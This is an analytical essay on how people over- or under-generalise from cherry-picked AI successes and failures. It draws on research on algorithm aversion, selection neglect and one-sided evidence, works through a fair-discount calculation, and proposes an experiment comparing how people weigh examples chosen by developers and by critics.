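A reader who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in "seventeen" will be put off using it for legal advice only if they think the two tasks are related. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied which results people generalise from. They showed participants how an unnamed language model had answered one question and asked whether this changed the model's chances of answering another correctly. The questions came from 79 types of task, in subjects such as law, chemistry and arithmetic.

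For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds, so Vafa and colleagues focused later rounds on pairs that were likely to change them. They collected 18,972 judgments and used them to train a program that predicts when people will change their minds. For random pairs, it predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Both figures may be too high because the training data overrepresented pairs that change minds, but the comparison between them is still informative.

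One example from Vafa and colleagues closely resembles a viral failure. According to the program, people who see a model answer a basic question about colour correctly are unlikely to revise their view of how it would do on a complex chemistry question, but they are more likely to do so if it gets the colour question wrong. Vafa and colleagues warn that this pattern doesn't hold for every pair of questions.

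Reacting more to an AI's failures than to its successes can be rational. Someone who expects a right answer 80% of the time should learn more from a wrong answer than from a right one, because a wrong answer is more surprising.

People also expected too much after successes. Some participants saw a model calculate an economic quantity correctly and became more confident that it could answer a basic arithmetic question, which it then got wrong. When Vafa and colleagues compared eight models, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best if users would rely on a model that seemed more than 50% likely to be right. If users required 99% confidence, GPT-4 came last, because people who had seen it do well trusted it on questions it couldn't answer. The gap was small (GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392), and all eight models are now old.

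### Giving up on a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies of how people react to errors by statistical forecasting models. Participants predicted how well business students had done, or how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Depending on their group, they first saw how accurate the model's forecasts were, a person's, both or neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's next forecasts or the person's. In most of the studies, that person was the participant.

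The model was the better choice throughout, since people's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about states. But participants who had seen the model's forecasts, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than those who hadn't. This held even for those who had seen it outperform the human forecaster, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.11). Seeing the human's mistakes didn't significantly reduce the share of participants who chose the human.

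It was reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model, since its forecasts for students were off by about 23 percentiles on average, which was probably worse than they had expected. But they were wrong to switch to a forecaster who was off by more.

Part of the double standard may come from people's confidence in themselves. In the study where the human forecaster was a stranger, seeing the stranger's errors did lower participants' confidence in that person, from 3.11 to 2.79 on a five-point scale. Confidence in the model fell from 3.30 to 2.86 among participants who saw only the model's errors.

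Later work limits how far the finding extends. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) reported three more studies and concluded that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Chatbot users have plenty of this control because they can reword a question or edit the answer, while someone looking at a screenshot can do neither. Anthis and colleagues note that other researchers have found people preferring algorithms to human judgment, or following automated advice too readily. People also don't seem to start out hostile to machines, since participants in the maths experiment expected ChatGPT to do better than a person before they saw its results.

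### When the public picks the easy failures

A mistake goes viral largely because people find the task easy. If readers also project human difficulty onto AI, they will treat these mistakes as the most informative ones, which would amplify the effect of the selection. This is an inference from separate findings, since none of these experiments selected failures the way the public does.

The maths experiment allows a rough estimate of the extra effect. ChatGPT's failures were unrelated to difficulty, so a failure picked at random would on average come from a problem that about 30% of people get wrong. Picking one from the easy set, which 9% get wrong, would deepen the fall in confidence by less than 2 percentage points, which is small compared with the fall that any failure causes. The extra effect was probably stronger with the parenting chatbot, where strange failures lowered confidence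 80% more than understandable ones.

The same mechanism inflates reactions to impressive demonstrations, because developers like to show their models succeeding at things that people find hard. In the maths experiment, replacing a randomly picked success with one on a problem that 87% of people get wrong would raise confidence by about 9 points. On those figures, projection helps a developer with a well-chosen demonstration more than it helps a critic with a well-chosen failure. However, participants were predicting whether the model would solve another hard problem, which favours the developer in this comparison. The result might well differ for an everyday task.

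The way developers present chatbots may strengthen both reactions. "Morgan" had a name and seemed to type, and ChatGPT was talking to Husk in voice mode when it miscounted the e's in "seventeen". If humanlike features encourage projection, as Dreyfuss and Raux argue, they may make a product's successes more impressive and its childish mistakes more damaging. The Morgan experiment doesn't test this directly, because it measured which problems people handed over, not how they reacted to a single mistake.

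A bad impression may also be harder to correct than a good one. In Dreyfuss and Raux's model, someone who stops using an AI no longer sees its results, so an opinion that is far too low can last indefinitely. Someone who starts using it because of a demonstration will see it fail. But a user who projects completely sums up all the results as a single level of ability, and so either gives the AI every task or stops using it, without learning to use it only where it does better than people.

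## Whether people discount critics' selection as much as developers'

Most people who watch a launch video presumably realise that the company chose what to show. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of whether they make a similar allowance for a critic's screenshot. Such a test would show people the same AI failure or success and vary only whether it came from a developer, a critic or a neutral tester.

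*Label Over Logic?* (2026) comes closest to testing this, with an experiment in which people judged possibly fallacious comments labelled as the work of a human, an AI or both. Participants gave lower ratings for trust and overall quality to comments labelled as an AI's work than to those labelled "Human+AI". The labels swayed them even though they were familiar with computers and used AI often. But readers can't tell from such a label whether the author gains by being believed, so the result doesn't show how people treat sources that do.

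The remaining evidence is indirect and comes from legal disputes, number games and investment advice. It suggests that many people don't allow enough for selection, even when the source is obviously selling something. The evidence that they are especially lenient with critics is much weaker.

### What a fair discount would be

Equal treatment isn't automatically the right standard. The discount is the share of an example's face-value weight that a reader should take away because somebody selected it. A convenient measure of weight is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, since the logarithms for independent pieces of evidence add up:

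fair discount = 1 − log(ratio after allowing for selection) ÷ log(ratio at face value)

At a 0% discount, the reader treats the example as if nobody had selected it, and at 100% the reader ignores it. The table below uses the invented rates from the earlier calculations. With those rates, the critic's failure and the developer's success each have a ratio of 50 before any discount.

| Attempts made to find one example | Fair discount on a critic's failure | Fair discount on a developer's success |
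|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 6% | 40% |
| 100 | 40% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 88% | Almost 100% |

The same discount is right for both sides only in the first row. If each side tries 100 times, the critic's failure keeps 60% of its weight and the developer's success only 12%. A developer needs fewer attempts to find a misleading example because, at these rates, the weak model succeeds at a hard task once in 100 attempts, while the strong one fails an easy prompt only once in 1,000. If a weak model could do the task by luck only once in a million attempts, the developer's success would keep about 70% of its weight after 100 attempts and would be better evidence than the critic's failure.

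A source that publishes every attempt, as Marcus and Davis largely did, removes most of the need for a discount, because readers can count the failures themselves. In other cases the considerations can conflict, as in an example from Marcus's reply to Alexander. In 2022 the instruction "Let's think step by step" had become popular because it improved GPT-3's scores on some tests. Davis added it to a question about when Sally's cow, which died yesterday, would be alive again. GPT-3 answered nine months, on the grounds that someone must bury the cow and that a new one takes nine months to be born. Marcus reports that Davis made the method fail on his first try. By the table, a failure on the first try deserves no discount. But Davis chose an example that he and Marcus had used before, so he had good reason to expect a failure, and readers have only Marcus's word for the number of tries. Readers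 could check the answer itself, because by then anyone could put the question to GPT-3.

That kind of check is often possible for critics' examples but less often for developers'. Anyone can re-run a prompt on a public model, at least until the company changes it, but nobody outside the company can re-run a demonstration of an unreleased one. Developers also decide who gets early access, and Marcus says that a Google researcher never answered his request to try Imagen. Google's first Gemini video showed that demonstrations can be staged, so one that nobody can repeat deserves an extra discount.

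Developers also have more money at stake than their critics, and their interest is more obvious. But critics have reputations and audiences, and someone known for a prediction has a reason to keep finding evidence for it. Marcus, for example, cheerfully accepts Alexander's description of his attacks on language models as a "shtick", and says he can retire if such models ever come to understand the world on their own.

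A source's motive matters only as a clue to what readers can't see, such as how long the source searched, what it left out and whether the example is genuine. A developer's financial interest is irrelevant if it commits to publishing the result of a single attempt and does so, whereas a failure that a critic with nothing to gain finds after trying 10,000 prompts is almost no evidence at the rates above. When readers know none of this, motive is a sensible basis for a guess, and a demonstration of an unreleased model will usually deserve a larger discount than a named critic's repeatable failure. But motive alone badly misleads readers about failures that spread as jokes. Most people who share them have nothing to sell and no argument to win, but millions of users did the searching, so a one-off failure of this kind may deserve the largest discount of all.

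### People who know they have heard one side

Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested how well people allow for the other side of a dispute when they know they have heard only one. Students read neutral summaries of six legal disputes. Some then read only the plaintiff's arguments or only the defendant's, while others acted as jurors and read both. Everyone estimated how many of 20 jurors had voted for the plaintiff.

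The experimenters told students repeatedly that the jurors had heard both sides, and they kept new facts out of the arguments, so a student could have guessed most of what the other side would argue. Even so, students who read only the plaintiff's case expected an average of 12.3 votes for the plaintiff, compared with 9.5 among those who read only the defendant's case and 11.3 among those who read both.

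The students who had read only one side were also more confident. When asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number, they gave ranges 10.4 votes wide, compared with 11.1 for students who had read both sides. They should have given wider ranges, since they knew less. Brenner and colleagues suggest that people feel confident when the information in front of them is consistent, and one side's story usually is. A feed that shows only AI blunders, or only triumphs, may have the same effect.

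The team repeated the experiment with 203 other students, who watched videos of actors playing the lawyers, and the gap grew. Students who saw only the plaintiff's lawyer expected 12.6 votes, those who saw only the defendant's expected 7.7, and those who saw both expected 9.9.

Both parties to a lawsuit have an interest in the outcome, and the plaintiff is attacking the defendant. If people made less allowance for the plaintiff's selection of evidence, the plaintiff's arguments should have moved estimates further from the two-sided figure than the defendant's did. In the written version, the plaintiff's case moved them by 1.0 vote and the defendant's by 1.8. In the video version, the shifts were 2.7 and 2.2. These results show no consistent advantage for the attacker, though the study wasn't designed for this comparison and the two sides' arguments may not have been equally strong.

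A final experiment tested a remedy on 149 students. Before estimating the vote, half of them rated whether the arguments they hadn't seen were likely to be weaker or stronger than those they had seen. Answering this question reduced the gap between plaintiff-only and defendant-only estimates from 7.1 votes to 2.7. These students rated the unseen side as only slightly weaker on average, which suggests that the students who weren't asked had mostly failed to think about the opponent's case rather than judged it to be poor.

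The bias was largest when both sides had strong and equally persuasive arguments. Disputes about AI are often like this, since critics and developers can each produce real and striking examples.

### Evidence that doesn't come to mind

People can disagree about how strong the missing side's legal arguments were. Enke (2020) used numbers instead in *What You See Is All There Is*, so every estimate had a correct answer.

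A computer drew six numbers at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150, and participants earned more the closer their estimates were to the average of the six. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then revealed all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 that the participant had chosen. If there were fewer than three of these, it added numbers from the other side to make three.

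In one round, participants first saw 150, and those who guessed "above" then saw 110, 150 and 110. These four numbers average 130. But the two hidden numbers had to be below 100, and such numbers average 70, so the best estimate was (150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) ÷ 6 = 110. The participants' mean estimate was about 119, roughly halfway between the correct answer and the naive answer of 130. A control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number gave a mean estimate of almost exactly 110.

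Participants knew the computer's rule and had to pass a quiz on it before starting. Nearly 80% also gave the correct average for numbers drawn only from above 100 or only from below it. Most of them therefore knew enough to correct for the selection.

Although the average correction was about halfway, very few participants consistently made a partial correction. About half used a recognisable method consistently, and 87% of those either corrected fully for the hidden numbers or ignored them completely. If people treat AI examples the same way, an average discount of 50% might mean that half the audience allows properly for the selection and the other half doesn't think of it.

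In one test of that explanation, Enke had the computer hide numbers at random, which left no selection to correct for, and many participants still ignored the hidden numbers. In another, the visible numbers were harder to average, and more people neglected the hidden ones, although correcting for those was no harder. A reader concentrating on a technical demonstration may likewise have less attention left for the runs that failed.

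Enke reduced neglect by telling some participants to "pay attention to those randomly drawn balls that are not shown to you". On a scale from 0 (the correct answer) to 1 (complete neglect), the average fell from 0.50 to 0.30 and the median from 0.50 to 0.10.

This is the best-replicated finding here. Enke's earlier experiments, which used 15 numbers instead of six, also showed the neglect, the split between two types of people and the benefit of a hint. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong selection neglect in an investment game where players learned from other people's outcomes. Because the task was different, this result supports the general finding but doesn't directly replicate Enke's.

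In Enke's experiment, a computer selected the evidence, so people can neglect selection even when nobody is trying to mislead them. This matters especially for AI failures that spread as jokes. It also suggests why people might treat developers and critics differently. If people don't think of the unseen attempts on their own, a company logo could work like Enke's hint and remind them to ask what the company left out, whereas a stranger's screenshot has no such reminder.

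### When the source has something to gain

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, studied a game in which a sender holds private information and decides whether to disclose it to a receiver. In the theory of disclosure set out earlier, the receiver assumes the worst about silence, which forces the sender to reveal nearly everything. In the experiment, senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't suspicious enough of the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this accurately on average, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more.

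Feedback didn't help in Enke's experiment, where participants learned the true answers to six practice estimates. Six may have been too few, or silence from another player may be easier to learn about than numbers missing from a screen. Either way, people who see an AI demonstration or a viral failure rarely find out how many attempts it took, so they get little feedback to learn from.

Advertising is a better parallel to a launch video, because everyone knows an advertisement is meant to sell something. In *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements*, Koehler and Mercer (2009) found that investment companies chose their better-performing funds to advertise, with the median advertised fund ranking somewhere between the 79th and the 100th percentile. In an experiment, both novice investors and financial professionals treated the advertised results as if nobody had selected them, unless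 the advertisement made the selection obvious.

This is evidence against the idea that a company's logo is enough to alert people to selection. The professionals surely knew that fund companies want customers, but this didn't lead them to ask about the funds missing from the page. In a second experiment, which used advertising from a large, well-known company, a simple cue about the wider set of funds reduced this neglect. People who reasoned better about statistics were also less prone to it. Koehler and Mercer conclude that people tend to overlook the larger set from which examples come, even though they understand selection well enough when they think about it. Brenner and colleagues, and Enke, reached similar conclusions in different ways.

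Some investors allow for a source's interests when their own money is at stake. Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?*, studied how trading on the New York Stock Exchange responded to analysts' recommendations. Analysts tend to be too positive, particularly when their firm helped sell the shares of the company they are rating. Large traders discounted the recommendations, buying after a "strong buy", doing nothing after a "buy" and selling after a "hold". They discounted more when the analyst had a conflict of interest. Small traders took the recommendations literally.

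These are real trades, not quiz answers, but the researchers inferred who was trading from order size. Large investors also have the staff and a strong incentive to study analysts' records. Someone scrolling past an AI demonstration is probably more like the small traders.

These studies all concern sources who want to look good. They show that people don't reliably discount claims properly, even when the source has an obvious motive to exaggerate. None of the studies compares these sources with ones who want someone else to look bad.

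### Whether criticism gets extra credit

Critics may benefit from sounding clever. In *Brilliant but Cruel*, Amabile (1983) asked people to read edited excerpts from real book reviews and judge the reviewers. They rated the negative reviewers as less likeable than the positive ones but more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had rated the content of the positive review as better and more forceful.

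If the same holds for AI, people may think that someone who writes a scathing thread knows more than an enthusiast whose argument is equally good. But Amabile measured what people thought of the reviewer, not how much the review changed their opinion of the book. A reputation for expertise could even make a critic less persuasive, since a careful reader would discount failures found by an expert more heavily than those found by an amateur.

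Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, resemble critics with money at stake, and some publish damaging reports on companies they have bet against. A sharp fall in the price after such a report wouldn't prove that investors had overlooked the author's motive, because the allegations might be true and the price might have fallen further if a neutral party had made them. To test whether investors discount critics as much as optimists, researchers would have to compare the market's reaction to each kind of source with how often similar reports proved accurate.

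Evidence from AI news coverage has a similar gap. If journalists quoted company executives twice as often as critics, readers would see more of the developers' chosen examples, but counting quotations wouldn't measure how much of this material readers believe. They might take both sides at face value, or be so used to company claims that they ignore them. The number of quotations also depends on things unrelated to trust, such as whether a company has just launched a product and whether a critic can be reached.

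The Forecasting Research Institute has found that experts' forecasts lagged behind progress on AI benchmarks. The experts may have given too much weight to critics' examples, shown ordinary caution about extending a steep trend, relied on studies of models that developers had already replaced, or discounted developers' examples too heavily. Any one of these could explain the lag. Separating the causes would require comparing similar experts who had seen different sets of examples.

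### A direct test

An experiment could settle much of this if it gave every participant a problem with a known right answer. The experimenters would describe a weak and a strong model with the failure and success rates used above, and a computer would pick one of the two at random. A source would run that model a stated number of times and publish one example of a stated type, if it found any. Participants would estimate the chance that the computer had picked the weak model and earn more for more accurate estimates.

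| What participants see | Correct belief in "weak" | Belief if they ignore selection |
|---|---|---|
| A failure from one prompt | 98% | 98% |
| A failure from 1,000 prompts | 61% | 98% |
| A success from one attempt | 2% | 2% |
| A success from 100 attempts | 39% | 2% |
| A failure from 1,000 prompts and a success from 100 attempts | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the most useful for comparing the two sides. People who discount both examples correctly, or discount neither, should stay at 50%. Only those who treat the examples unequally will move. Someone who allows for the selection behind the success but takes the failure at face value should end up about 97% sure that the model is weak.

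This alone wouldn't show whether people were reacting to the source or to the type of news, because critics usually publish failures and developers usually publish successes. The experimenters would have to vary the two separately. Some participants would see a failure from the developer and a success from the critic, others would see the usual pairing, and a third group would see both examples from a neutral tester. The correct answers would be the same in every group because every source follows the same announced rule. Participants might not believe that a company would follow a rule that made it publish its own failures, so they should first have to pass a quiz on the procedure, as Enke's participants did. An actual employee of an AI company and an actual critic could press the button that starts the runs, so that the source labels would be true.

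In other versions, participants wouldn't learn the number of attempts, since people usually don't in practice. The experimenters could tell them that the critic was equally likely to have tried one prompt or 1,000, so the correct belief after a failure is 62%. This version would show whether the word "developer" or "critic" alone makes people think of the missing attempts. Another group could get the same material with a hint like Enke's. If the hint changes answers about the critic but not about the developer, people were probably already thinking about the developer's selection.

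The results should include the full spread of answers as well as the averages. Suppose half of participants answer 61% after a failure from 1,000 prompts, and half answer 98%. A five-point difference in average belief between two sources would then mean that the share of people ignoring selection differed by about 14 percentage points. A little over 200 people per source would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

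Invented models with known rates leave out much of what makes real examples persuasive, so a second stage should use real ones. Participants would see actual screenshots and demonstrations with the source's name assigned at random, then predict how often the model fails on a set of prompts that the experimenters had fixed in advance and run in full. Participants should also state their opinion of AI before they start, because enthusiasts may discount critics and sceptics may discount developers. In a mixed sample, these biases could cancel out, making it appear that participants treat both sources equally.
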